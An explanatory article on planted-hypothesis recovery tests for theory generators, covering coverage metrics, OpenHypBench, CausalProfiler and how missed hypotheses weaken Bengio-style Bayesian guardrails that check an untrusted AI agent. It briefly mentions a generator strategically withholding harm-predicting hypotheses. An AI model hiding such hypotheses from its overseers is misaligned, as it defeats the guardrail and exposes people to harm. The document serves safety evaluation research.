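# Planted-hypothesis recovery tests for theory generators

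## What the test measures and why missing hypotheses matter

A planted-hypothesis recovery test checks whether a system that proposes explanations can find the right one. The tester chooses a hypothesis, generates data from it, gives the system only the data, and then looks for the hypothesis among the system's proposals. This lets the tester check the proposals against a known answer, which isn't available for real data from a laboratory or hospital.

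The test evaluates theory generators, which propose hypotheses to explain the data they receive. Some search for equations, some draw diagrams of cause and effect, and some are language models that write their hypotheses in sentences. Usually a later step compares a generator's proposals with the data and ranks or discards them.

Because a later step evaluates the proposals, a wrong one does little damage. It fits the data badly and drops down the ranking after using some computing time. The evaluation can't recover an omitted hypothesis, because it ranks only the ones it receives, and one of those always comes first. Similarly, a blood test can rule out a disease on a doctor's list of possible diagnoses, but nobody orders the test for a disease that no one thought of. Sometimes every proposal fits badly, which reveals the gap. But if a wrong hypothesis fits the available data as well as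 the true one, the ranking gives no sign that the true one is missing.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The standard mathematics for weighing hypotheses is Bayesian inference, which uses three quantities. The prior is how probable a hypothesis is before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is how probable the hypothesis is once the data are in. To get it, multiply prior by likelihood for each hypothesis, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

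P(hypothesis | data) = P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis) / total over all hypotheses

Suppose one coin in a hundred has two heads, the rest are fair, and a coin picked at random lands heads ten times in a row. The two-headed hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 1, so their product is 0.01. The fair-coin hypothesis has a prior of 0.99 and a likelihood of 1/1,024, so their product is about 0.00097. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives the two-headed hypothesis a posterior of about 91%.

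Now suppose nobody thought of two-headed coins. The fair coin is then the only hypothesis, and the total contains only its own product. Dividing by that total gives the fair coin a posterior of 100%, with no sign that a hypothesis is missing. Its tiny likelihood doesn't reveal the omission either, because a fair coin produces any particular sequence of ten tosses with probability 1/1,024.

### The safety case: Scientist AI

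Such omissions matter most when someone plans to rely on the posterior for safety. In his 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, Yoshua Bengio proposed an AI that has no goals, takes no actions and only generates theories. A second network would answer questions by averaging all the theories' answers, weighted by each theory's posterior. One question could be whether an action would cause major harm, and the system would reject any action whose probability of harm exceeded a small threshold set by people.

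*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops this into a research plan called Scientist AI. A "world model" proposes causal theories to explain the observations, and an "inference machine" computes probabilities from them. One intended use is as a guardrail to check the actions of another AI agent that people do not fully trust. The argument for averaging over theories is that ordinary training can settle on one explanation when several fit equally well. If one of those explanations predicts a disaster, a safe system should not pick another and carry on.

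In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes adding a new compound to a water supply, and three theories of what the compound would do there fit the evidence.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks down quickly | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| Breaks down slowly | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| Reacts with chlorine to form a poison | 0.1 | 50% |

The weighted average is about 5.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the action. If the generator never proposes the chlorine theory, the other two share its weight, the average falls to about 0.13%, and the guardrail allows the action. In general, if the missing theories hold a share m of the posterior and predict harm with average probability q, and the remaining theories predict it with average probability a, the guardrail underestimates the risk by m × (q − a). A missing theory that predicts less harm than the rest makes the guardrail too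 cautious, which is a less serious error.

Even when the list of theories is complete, averaging their predictions can underestimate harm, because incorrect theories can outweigh a correct one that predicts it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies guardrails that rely on the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. If several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the correct theory's, even if nobody knows which theory that is.

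Real theories are not equally plausible, so one version of their rule first removes the less plausible ones from the committee. It ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all higher-ranked theories. The guardrail then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, that estimate is at least as high as the true theory's at every step. The proof shows that the true theory stays on the list, which requires its prior to be above zero. A generator that never proposes the true theory in effect gives it a prior of zero, so the guarantee does not apply.

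In their experiment, an agent chose among ten slot-machine arms, and an arm exploded if its reward exceeded a threshold. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but collected little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent died often. The averaging guardrail reached zero deaths under strict harm thresholds but let the agent die often under loose ones. The experiment did not test the effect of missing hypotheses, because the agent started with all 1,024 possible reward patterns, and no realistic theory generator starts with a complete list.

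*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper on Scientist AI, compares the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Without visiting every spot, a searcher can't be sure of having found them all. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in older sampling methods that move through the space of hypotheses by small random changes. When the good hypotheses are few and far apart, these methods can take exponentially longer to reach them all. The Scientist AI plan builds on GFlowNets, neural networks trained to sample candidates in proportion to a score, which are meant to do better. With unlimited computing power, they should converge on the right posterior, but this doesn't tell us which hypotheses a particular network trained with limited computing power has missed.

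The 2025 plan offers a partial remedy by giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, but this only protects against overlooking known theories. In the newest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a component called the Explainer suggests statements that might account for the evidence, and a Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its suggestions, but it has to generate any explanation that no source has put forward. The paper's safety theorem covers Predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and it explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. The Explainer's failure to suggest a dangerous mechanism would seem to be one of those mistakes, so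 somebody has to measure how often it happens.

### The test in four steps

1. Draw a hypothesis from some collection. This is the planted hypothesis.
2. Generate data from it.
3. Give the data to the theory generator and collect its proposals, up to a fixed number. That number is the proposal budget.
4. Score the result by checking whether the planted hypothesis is among the proposals.

For example, the tester draws the equation y = x² + x and computes y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 0, 2, 6 and 12. The generator sees the four (x, y) pairs and may make three proposals. It returns y = 4x − 1, y = 2^(x+1) − 2 and y = x(x + 1).

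The straight line misses every point by one. The exponential formula hits the first three points and then gives 14 where the data have 12. The last proposal is the planted formula in factored form, so the tester counts a recovery. A scoring program that compared the formulas character by character would have counted a miss. The order of the proposals does not matter, because the evaluation step ranks them. The test measures only whether the right hypothesis is among the proposals that step would receive.

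Statisticians and cognitive scientists have run checks like this on their own models for years. In parameter recovery, researchers estimate a model's parameters from real people's responses, simulate new responses from those estimates, fit the model again, and check whether the new estimates match the original ones. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* sets out this procedure for a psychological test. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a practical guide to this kind of modelling that later recovery studies cite.

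Model recovery tests how well model fitting identifies which of several given models produced a dataset. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* simulated 1,250 datasets from each of four models, fitted all four models to every dataset, and counted how often each fitted best. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* did a similar exercise with two models, and the correct model won 104 out of 120 times for one and 101 out of 120 for the other. These are good scores, but the correct model was always among the candidates. In a planted-hypothesis test, the generator has to write the list of candidates itself.

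*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a preprint about a model of how people allocate humanitarian aid, traces planted-truth tests to parameter recovery and to simulation-based calibration, a related check on whether a method's posterior probabilities are correct. Nowak generated 5.6 million simulated sessions from a hidden set of moral preferences, and the model passed all sixteen checks fixed in advance. This is evidence that the method can find preferences of the kind Nowak planted, but not yet evidence about real people's preferences, because the model has never been trained on real data.

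### Equations and causal graphs

Most of the material for planted tests of theory generators comes from two fields, because in both it is easy to state a hypothesis exactly and generate data from it.

The first is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the shape of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer has to find the shape as well. Programs usually store a formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The tree for x² + x, with the square written as x × x, has a plus sign at the top. One branch leads to a multiplication sign with two x's below it, and the other leads to a single x. The factored form x(x + 1) is the same function but a different tree, with the multiplication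 sign at the top.

Trees make it easy to draw random formulas and sort them by size. Generators must leave some formulas out because the number of trees grows so quickly with size. With only addition and multiplication, and only x and 1 at the tips, there are 64 trees with two operations and about 35 billion with ten. Many of these represent the same function, but there are still too many to check them all.

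The second field is causal discovery, which tries to work out from data what causes what. Its hypotheses are directed acyclic graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. "Rain → wet grass ← sprinkler" is one. A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. To plant a hypothesis, the tester draws a graph, chooses the equations and the noise, and simulates a table of values. The generator gets the table but not the graph. Three variables allow 25 graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow more than four billion billion.

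Some of these graphs may be impossible to distinguish using the data. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z. The same statistical independences would hold if both arrows were reversed, or if Y caused both X and Z, so passive observations may look identical in all three cases. An experiment can help, because forcing X to a new value changes Y only in the first case. Hypotheses belong to the same equivalence class if they can't be distinguished using the available data, or if they state the same thing in different forms, as x² + x and x(x + 1) do.

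Causal discovery is the closer match to Scientist AI, because Scientist AI's theories are causal models. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that its preferred methods have so far worked only on short theories in narrow domains. Success on a graph of ten variables doesn't show that a generator can produce a theory of how an action could hurt people.

### Recovery rate, coverage and admissible-set coverage

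People can mean three different things when they say that a generator finds the right hypotheses.

The recovery rate is the share of planted hypotheses that the generator proposes within its budget. If the tester plants 200 formulas and finds 130 of them among the proposals, the recovery rate is 65%. The rate depends on which formulas the tester plants.

The tester wants to know the generator's coverage, which is the recovery rate it would have if the true hypothesis came from the target population. This population contains all the hypotheses the tester wants the generator to be able to propose. Each hypothesis h has a weight w(h), and the weights sum to one. If r(h) is the chance that the generator proposes h when h produced the data, coverage is the sum of w(h) × r(h) over the whole population. Coverage is normally an estimate because nobody can plant every hypothesis in a large population.

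For a single dataset, the admissible set contains all the hypotheses in some stated space that are consistent with the data. Admissible-set coverage is the share of this set that the generator proposes. The planted hypothesis gets no extra credit for having produced the data.

The small equation shows how much these measures can differ. Without the fourth data point, only 0, 2 and 6 remain, and x² + x and 2^(x+1) − 2 both fit perfectly. Suppose no other formula in the stated space fits, and the generator always proposes the polynomial and never the exponential. Its admissible-set coverage is 50%. Its recovery rate is 100% if the tester plants only the polynomial, and 0% if the tester plants only the exponential. If the target population gives the polynomial a weight of 0.9 and the exponential 0.1, coverage weighted by that population is 90%.

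A guardrail that averages over theories needs the generator to propose all the plausible theories for the given data. Admissible-set coverage comes close to measuring this, except that a theory with a high posterior should count for more. A guardrail that takes the worst case over every proposal needs only the true theory to be on the list. If the true theory comes from the target population, the chance that this second guardrail underestimates the true theory's probability of harm is at most one minus coverage.

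A generator with 90% coverage goes wrong at most one time in ten, but it could still miss every theory that predicts harm if those theories make up a tenth of the population. It could miss them because of a blind spot or through strategic omission, the deliberate withholding of hypotheses because of their content.

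## Choosing which hypotheses to plant

Coverage is a weighted average over the target population, so a tester needs to define that population before estimating coverage. The tester first chooses a hypothesis language, which determines what counts as a hypothesis, for example any formula that combines up to five variables by addition and multiplication. The tester then chooses the features that sort hypotheses into strata (groups of similar hypotheses), such as the number of operations in a formula or the type of mechanism in a causal model, and finally assigns each stratum a weight.

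Suppose a generator recovers 90% of the mechanisms with a single cause, 60% of those with two separate causes, and 20% of those in which one cause changes the effect of another. If these three types have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the generator's coverage is 67%. If the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its coverage is 35%. A tester who picks the weights after seeing the results could report almost any coverage between 20% and 90%, so the tester has to write down the weights before the sampling starts.

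The most useful weights approximate how often each kind of hypothesis is true in the setting where the generator will work. Coverage then approximates the chance that the generator's list includes the true hypothesis. A tester who worries mainly about disasters can report the recovery rate for mechanisms that predict harm separately. This is clearer than giving those mechanisms extra weight, because coverage would then no longer approximate that chance.

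People often describe the population only after someone else has collected it. For example, *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) charts the Feynman database, a popular collection of physics formulas, by number of variables, formula length and share of formulas with physical units. Those are sensible features to list, but nobody chose their proportions in the database to match a population of interest.

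### The Space of Interest

Causal modelling has a better-developed way of specifying the population. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates random causal models for testing other software. The user first defines a Space of Interest, which consists of a class of structural causal models, a class of causal queries and a class of data. A causal query is a question such as "how much would sales change on average if the price went up by a dollar?" The user can leave out the queries when testing causal discovery, because the answer is the causal graph itself.

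The settings cover the number of variables, the density of arrows, the share of variables hidden from the method under test, the form of the equations, the noise and the number of data rows. In a worked example, a marketing team wants to know why customers stay. The team asks for 10 to 20 variables with three to eight values each, because finer categories would be hard to interpret. It hides 10% to 30% of the variables, because it can't measure everything. It also asks for dense graphs, with 70% of the possible arrows, because its real variables are strongly correlated. A critic can dispute each choice, which is much harder with a benchmark somebody assembled by hand without giving reasons.

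The program then draws a graph, assigns a mechanism to each variable and simulates the data. Proposition 5.1 in the paper gives a coverage guarantee for models whose variables take a limited number of values. Coverage here refers to what the sampler can produce, not what a theory generator can propose. In these models, random noise selects one of several lookup tables, and the selected table gives a variable's value for every combination of its causes' values. If the mechanisms include every possible table, the sampler has a positive probability of generating any given dataset in the space.

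The proof first shows that the random procedure for drawing arrows can produce any graph the space allows. It then shows that, for any such graph, the complete set of tables can reproduce the behaviour of any discrete model without hidden common causes, including its behaviour under interventions. The program creates hidden causes afterwards by concealing some of the variables. Any dataset and any query can then come up by chance.

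Including every table soon becomes impractical. A variable with three possible values and one yes-or-no cause has 3² = 9 possible tables. A variable with four possible values and three four-valued causes has 4⁶⁴, which is more than 10³⁸. The program therefore also offers samplers that use only some of the tables, but the guarantee applies only to the exhaustive sampler and doesn't cover continuous variables.

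### Why a positive probability is not enough

Even where the guarantee holds, some hypotheses may almost never come up. If a cause and an effect have seven possible values each, there are 7⁷ = 823,543 tables from one to the other. Only nine of these are straight lines, of which seven are constant, one rises one step at a time and one falls one step at a time. A sampler that picks tables uniformly would draw a straight line about once in 91,500 attempts, so a tester who planted 1,000 hypotheses this way would almost certainly learn nothing about linear ones.

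Panayiotou and colleagues generated 9,600 small models, measured their properties, and found that most mechanisms were neither linear nor monotonic (consistently rising or consistently falling). They warn that linear models remain unlikely unless the user asks for them. Some settings also had less effect than their names suggest. Even when the program hid 30% of the variables, 83% of the models had no hidden common cause behind any two visible variables. The entropy of the data, a measure of its randomness, rose from 1.35 with two lookup tables per mechanism to 3.15 with ten, but fell back to 2.24 with fifty, so adding more tables could reduce variety.

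Stratified sampling would deal with much of this, and the paper lists it as future work. The tester decides how many hypotheses each stratum needs and keeps drawing until every stratum has enough. This is easy for a feature that the tester sets directly, such as the number of variables, but takes more work for one that emerges from the random draw. At the rate above, a tester would have to generate about 600 small models to get 100 with a hidden common cause. Reweighting the strata afterwards can correct for unequal numbers, but it can't help with a stratum that has no planted hypotheses.

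No sampler can be balanced on every feature at once. Under 1% of the seven-value tables are one-to-one, meaning that each value of the cause gives a different value of the effect, so a uniform draw rarely picks one. Increasing their share would make the draw uneven in some other respect. This is another reason to list in advance the features that matter.

The choice of space also affects which method looks best. In one experiment, four neural methods estimated the average effect of an intervention in linear models with 15 to 20 variables. DCM had a mean error of 0.15, while the other three had errors above 0.42. The experimenters then replaced the linear equations with small neural networks and kept the number of variables and rows the same. DCM now had the largest error of the four, and VACA, which had failed to return a usable answer in 53% of the linear cases, had the smallest.

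Those methods estimate effects rather than propose theories, so a second experiment, on causal discovery, is more relevant. It compared three standard algorithms in two spaces. "Distance" is the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn the proposed graph into the true one, and "recall" is the share of true arrows that the algorithm found.

| Algorithm | Distance, 10–20 variables, 1,000 rows | Recall | Distance, 30–50 variables, 50 rows | Recall |
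|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectLiNGAM | 38 | 0.58 | 303 | 0.30 |
| GES | 59 | 0.63 | 225 | 0.20 |
| PC | 52 | 0.25 | 146 | 0.05 |

DirectLiNGAM has the best distance score in the first space and the worst in the second, where PC scores best by proposing very few arrows. The true graphs in the second space had about three arrows per variable, or roughly 120 in total, so an empty graph would have scored about 120 and beaten all three generators. Recall is a better measure of what a generator misses. GES has the highest recall in the first space, and DirectLiNGAM has the highest in the second. The spaces differ in both size and amount of data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that a ranking from one space may not carry over to another.

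### Where planted hypotheses come from

In symbolic regression, the planted formulas most commonly come from textbooks. The Feynman database takes its formulas from Richard Feynman's lectures on physics. The review *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes it as the largest database in the field, with one to nine variables per formula. Its main set of 100 equations comes from mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum physics, according to *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024). The set leaves out biology, economics and most of chemistry.

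Many of the formulas listed in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) are short products and ratios. Two of them, I.12.1 and I.12.5, are each one variable times another. They describe different physical laws, but a generator given only columns of numbers has to recover the same hypothesis twice, so a recovery rate over 100 equations covers fewer than 100 distinct hypotheses. A language model may also have memorised famous laws. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) points out that the database draws its variables from unrealistic ranges. A later benchmark, SRSD, keeps the formulas but replaces the ranges.

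A tester can avoid famous laws by having a computer generate random formulas from a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining variables and operations. The supply is unlimited, but the sampling method affects which formulas are common. The simplest method is to treat all expression trees as equally likely, which favors large formulas. Among trees of up to ten operations built from x, 1, addition and multiplication, about 93% have exactly ten operations and only about one in 400,000 has five or fewer. Formulas that can be written in many ways also come up more often. Of the 64 trees with two operations, six equal x² + x and only two equal x³. Most testers would therefore do better to choose the size first, then draw a formula of that size and remove duplicates.

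Other made-up formulas have their own patterns. The twelve-variable test formulas in *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) are long sums with a few products, and each variable appears exactly once. Only four of the twelve functions in the Nguyen set, a widely used benchmark, contain numerical constants, so a generator that was bad at finding constants could still do well on it.

Published physics formulas use some operations far more often than others, whereas random generation would use them all equally often. *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* (2024) counted how often each operation occurs in three collections of physics formulas and found similar patterns in all three. In the Feynman collection, multiplication had a frequency of 0.22 and addition 0.026. A tester could adjust a random grammar to match these frequencies, which would produce unfamiliar formulas that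 use operations in the usual proportions.

Matching planted hypotheses to the literature only makes sense if the hypotheses we want the generator to find resemble published ones. Published formulas are the ones people managed to find, and they are probably skewed towards relationships that are short, easy to manipulate and useful for teaching. A theory generator is most valuable when it proposes something nobody has published, and we don't know whether unpublished hypotheses have the same mixture of operations as published ones.

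The remaining approach is to take the variables from a real dataset and invent new relationships between them. The data look like hospital or credit records, but the answers aren't in any textbook. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes planted hypotheses of a similar kind, with five synthetic tasks alongside seven real-world ones. Its 194 datasets come from only twelve tasks, so the number of datasets is a poor measure of how varied the hypotheses are. This approach over-represents relationships that their inventor finds plausible.

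### OpenHypBench

*Searching for What Matters* (2026), by researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark with 351 planted mechanisms in 15 tasks. The tasks are based on public datasets, three each for census data, online shopping, education, finance and health. The researchers kept the names, types and individual distributions of the variables, discarded the original rows, and built a new structural causal model for each task. Each model generated one to ten million new rows with 53 to 65 visible variables. Some of these variables are decoys, which correlate with a real cause but don't affect the outcome.

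A theory generator receives the table and the name of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer leaves. The input doesn't specify how many mechanisms there are or which variables they involve. A full hypothesis must give the variables, the form of the relationship, its direction, the group it applies to and the size of the effect. One example is that customers whose last purchase was more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator uses the causal model, which is hidden from the generator, to simulate interventions and check each claim.

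The mechanisms belong to seven families, and some were much easier to recover than others.

| Family | What happens | Planted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone threshold | Crossing a cut-off changes the outcome | 30 | Low for all methods |
| Non-monotone | The effect is strongest at both extremes or in the middle | 47 | Varied between methods |
| Derived feature | A ratio, product or difference of variables matters | 50 | 0.58–0.84 for the stronger methods |
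| Interaction reversal | A second variable flips the direction of the effect | 71 | Varied between methods |
| Subpopulation-specific | The effect exists only in one group | 57 | Low |
| Simpson's reversal | The overall trend runs opposite to the trend within groups | 47 | Low |
| Mediation | The cause acts through an intermediate variable | 49 | Moderate for agents |

Recall on thresholds is surprisingly low, given that a threshold is the simplest idea in the table. To recover one, the generator has to name the right variable, find where the relationship changes, and estimate the size of the effect to within 10% of the true value.

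The researchers' own system, HypAgent, had the highest recall overall, at 0.51, and in five of the seven families. In each round, a language model suggests six variables to investigate, a quick check selects the one that accounts for most of the unexplained variation, and the model writes code to turn it into a precise hypothesis. HypAgent then subtracts the variation it has explained and starts again. A language model given a conventional prediction program's ranking of the variables came second overall, at 0.40. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 0.39, and a language model that couldn't run code reached 0.33.

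The PC algorithm scored 0.00, mostly because of the hypothesis language. PC produces arrows between variables, which cannot represent a condition or the size of an effect.

HypAgent's misses also depend on the language. It missed 172 of the 351 mechanisms. In 87 cases it had a relevant variable but the wrong form of relationship, in 53 it missed the variable, and in 32 it got the size of the effect wrong. If the mechanisms in the target population didn't include effect sizes, those 32 would presumably count as recoveries and recall would rise to about 60%. If finding a relevant variable were enough, recall would be about 85%. A guardrail needs more than the variable, because a theory that names the right chemical but sets the dangerous dose too high could still allow a harmful action.

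The quick check in HypAgent's search could make it miss variables whose effects cancel out on average. The check tests one variable at a time and drops any that explains less than 2% of the remaining variation. Suppose a drug helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally. The average outcome is the same at every dose, so the check would drop the drug before HypAgent looked for a second variable that flips its effect. Because an overall recall of 0.51 can't reveal this gap, recovery rates should be reported by family, with perfectly balanced reversals counted separately.

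The target population should also specify the number of mechanisms in each dataset, because this number affects scores. In separate runs, the researchers varied it and measured F1, which combines recall with the share of proposals that are correct. HypAgent's F1 rose from 0.47 with five planted mechanisms to about 0.63 with fifty, probably in part because a guess is more likely to be correct when there are more mechanisms to find. Doubling the number of variables from 50 to 100 lowered F1 from 0.61 to 0.45. A tester who plants dozens of mechanisms in each table may therefore overestimate how well the generator would do on real data with only a few.

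### Blind spots shared by the planter and the generator

OpenHypBench's candidate mechanisms came from Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic. For each task and family, the researchers gave it the list of variables, the outcome and four examples, and asked for hypotheses that were plausible in the field. They kept those that fitted their structured format. The same model later made the final decision on whether a proposal matched a planted mechanism. Every tested method that used a language model ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, also made by Anthropic.

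A kind of mechanism that Claude models rarely produce will probably be missing from both the planted set and the proposals. Its absence doesn't lower the recovery rate, because the test counts only planted mechanisms. Suppose the planter never produces a share b of the target population. If the generator recovers a fraction r of the mechanisms the planter does produce and a smaller fraction s of the rest, the test overestimates coverage by b × (r − s), however many mechanisms the same model plants. With b = 0.3, r = 0.51 and s = 0.1, true coverage is about 39%. These values of b and s are invented, and OpenHypBench has no data for estimating the real ones.

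The closest evidence comes from language models that take tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They scored each model relative to the average of a group of reference models, both on its own test and on one written by people. The models' relative scores were higher on their own tests, by 0.103 on average in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

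Most of this advantage came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key tends to repeat it when it takes the test, and this accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A planted-hypothesis test largely avoids this problem, because a simulator generates the data from a known answer. It doesn't remove the model's tendency to set questions on topics it is good at, but that added only about 0.025 in mathematics and 0.008 in language understanding.

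Those numbers are only partly reassuring. Writing a mathematics exam allows less freedom than inventing a causal mechanism of any kind. More importantly, the measure compares models with one another, so a blind spot shared by all seven would not show up.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote texts in languages with little online material, translated them and judged the translations. Each model ranked itself first. When the models wrote the texts but separate software scored the translations, they ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own tests than on the other models' tests. When they also judged the translations, this bias grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even though the instructions asked for varied topics and styles.

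They also found that when models had to write a text and its translation together, they produced texts that were easier for them to translate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error score for translating from Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7. OpenHypBench's prompt similarly required the model to give the roles of the variables, the form of the relationship and the expected effect along with each planted hypothesis. This may have steered the model towards mechanisms that it could specify neatly.

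The judging stage is a smaller concern, because a proposal in OpenHypBench has to pass a simulated intervention and a comparison of its variables, conditions and effect before the judge sees it. That leaves limited room for the favouritism that *Play Favorites* (2025) found in Claude and GPT judges, which tend to give higher scores to other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such tendency. The shared model family should also have little effect on the ranking of the language-model methods, since they all use the same model. The 0.51 itself, however, could mislead readers who take it as coverage of mechanisms in general. *Searching for What Matters* leaves comparisons across model families to future work.

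### Ways around the shared blind spot

The most direct remedy is to get planted hypotheses from several independent authors, including people from different fields and models from different developers. They should work without seeing the generator's proposals or one another's lists. The tester can then run every generator on every author's hypotheses and compare the recovery rates. If a generator recovers far more of the hypotheses written by a model from its own family than of the others, and other generators don't also do better on those hypotheses, the two models probably share a blind spot.

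Yuan and colleagues reduced the measured bias to almost zero by having several models pool their topics, rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers. The correlation between the generated tests and tests written by people rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

That method gives more weight to a model whose test produces results similar to those of the combined test, and a planted-hypothesis test should not copy this. The weighting makes sense for removing errors from an exam, but in a planted test, the model whose results disagree with the rest may be the only one planting mechanisms that the generators miss. Reducing its weight would hide that gap. Using more models also can't fix a blind spot that all of them share, perhaps because they learned from much the same text.

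With mechanical enumeration, nobody has to think of the hypotheses. The tester defines a hypothesis language, and a program lists everything it can express. Sixty variables, with nine possible cut-offs each and two directions, give 1,080 threshold hypotheses. The same variables give 3,540 ways to choose one as a cause and another that flips its effect. A random draw from such a list includes mechanisms that no language model would rate as plausible, some of them silly. HypAgent would probably do worse on these implausible mechanisms, because it relies on a language model's general knowledge to decide where to look.

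To measure that drop, a tester could plant some mechanisms suggested by a language model and some from the mechanical list, with the same mix of families and effect sizes in both groups. The difference in recovery rates would show how much the generator depends on a hypothesis sounding familiar. The two groups should remain separate strata, because a mechanism drawn at random is usually less likely to be true in practice than one an expert would suggest. The mechanical list is also limited to mechanisms its language can express. OpenHypBench rejects causal loops, for example, so a list built on its rules would exclude a mechanism in which debt causes missed payments and missed payments cause more debt.

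The tester can also reserve whole families of hypotheses for testing and keep them out of the generator's training data, its prompts and the examples its developers use to improve it. *Searching for What Matters* recommends new mechanisms and parameters for future evaluations, since new rows from a published causal model would leave the answers unchanged. Even with those changes, a developer who knows the seven families could build a generator that searches for exactly those seven. A reserved family might contain effects that appear only when three variables all cross their thresholds, which a generator designed to check variables in pairs could miss. Each reserved family is useful only until the developers learn its results, so a tester who expects to repeat the test needs several.

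## Generating data from which the planted hypothesis can be recovered

A miss counts against the generator only if the data were sufficient to identify the planted hypothesis. In the earlier example, x² + x and 2^(x+1) − 2 fit the first three points equally well, so a generator that has one guess and proposes the exponential has made no mistake. The fourth point rules out the exponential, so proposing it is an error once the data include that point.

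Even an ideal generator can miss the planted hypothesis, so the tester needs to know the recovery ceiling, which is the recovery rate that such a generator would reach on the same data with the same proposal budget. A recovery rate of 60% is poor if the ceiling is 95% and very good if the ceiling is 62%.

### Parameter values, range and sample size

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt et al., 2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, gives the example of x² and x² + log x, which are practically the same for large x if the data are slightly noisy. Suppose the tester draws x between 100 and 200 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 100, which is at most 1% of y. The logarithm adds about 5 to y, so detecting it at three standard errors would take about 3,600 data points. If the competing formula can include a constant, the number rises to about 2.3 million, because the logarithm hardly changes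 over this range and x² + 5 fits almost as well. Near x = 0.1, the logarithm makes up nearly all of y, and a few dozen points with 1% noise would reveal it.

A badly chosen parameter can also hide a mechanism. If customers become more likely to leave 47 days after their last purchase, but every simulated customer bought something in the past 30 days, the data contain no trace of the effect. In a causal model, X might raise Z by two units directly and lower it by two units through Y. With linear equations and Gaussian noise, the data then look exactly like data from X → Y ← Z, where X has no effect on Z.

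The tester can avoid such cases by choosing only parameters that give every part of the hypothesis a visible effect. The resulting estimate of coverage would then apply only to strong mechanisms, and some real ones are weak. It is better to include effect strength among the features that define the strata.

Adding some noise can make a planted formula easier to recover. In *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026) simulated a quantity x whose next value is 3.4x(1 − x²)e^(−x²) plus noise, and gave 2,000 observations to a program that searches for formulas. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.04, x stayed in such a narrow range that the program found a good approximation but not the exact formula. At 0.4, the noise pushed x over a wider range and the program recovered the formula exactly. At 4 and above, the noise was too great for the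 program to identify the formula.

Even then, the program correctly detected that x affects a second variable in the simulation. The ceiling on recovery therefore depends on how much detail a hypothesis must contain. On the noisiest data, it was high for the causal link and close to zero for the exact formula.

Some planted hypotheses remain ambiguous even with perfect measurements. A wave that keeps its shape and moves at a constant speed c satisfies the one-way wave equation, u_t = −c·u_x, even if a more complicated equation produced it. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) discusses such a case. Data from two waves moving at different speeds would rule out the one-way equation, which allows only one speed.

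Randomly drawn systems can have the same problem. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a result that a randomly drawn sparse linear system, in which most variables don't affect most others, has a positive probability of being impossible to identify from its data. For example, if two variables stay fixed at 1 and 2 throughout a run, the data from that run can't show whether a third variable grows in proportion to the first or the second. The tester could fix this by running the system again from different starting values. For noisy data from partial differential equations, *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger and Scholl, 2024) provides algorithms with thresholds for judging whether the equation is unique.

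Recovery can also fall when the data are sound. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three neural generators 100 points from y = x². The recovery rate dropped sharply when they shifted the points away from the networks' training range. The shifted points identify x² just as well, so these misses should be counted as failures of the generators.

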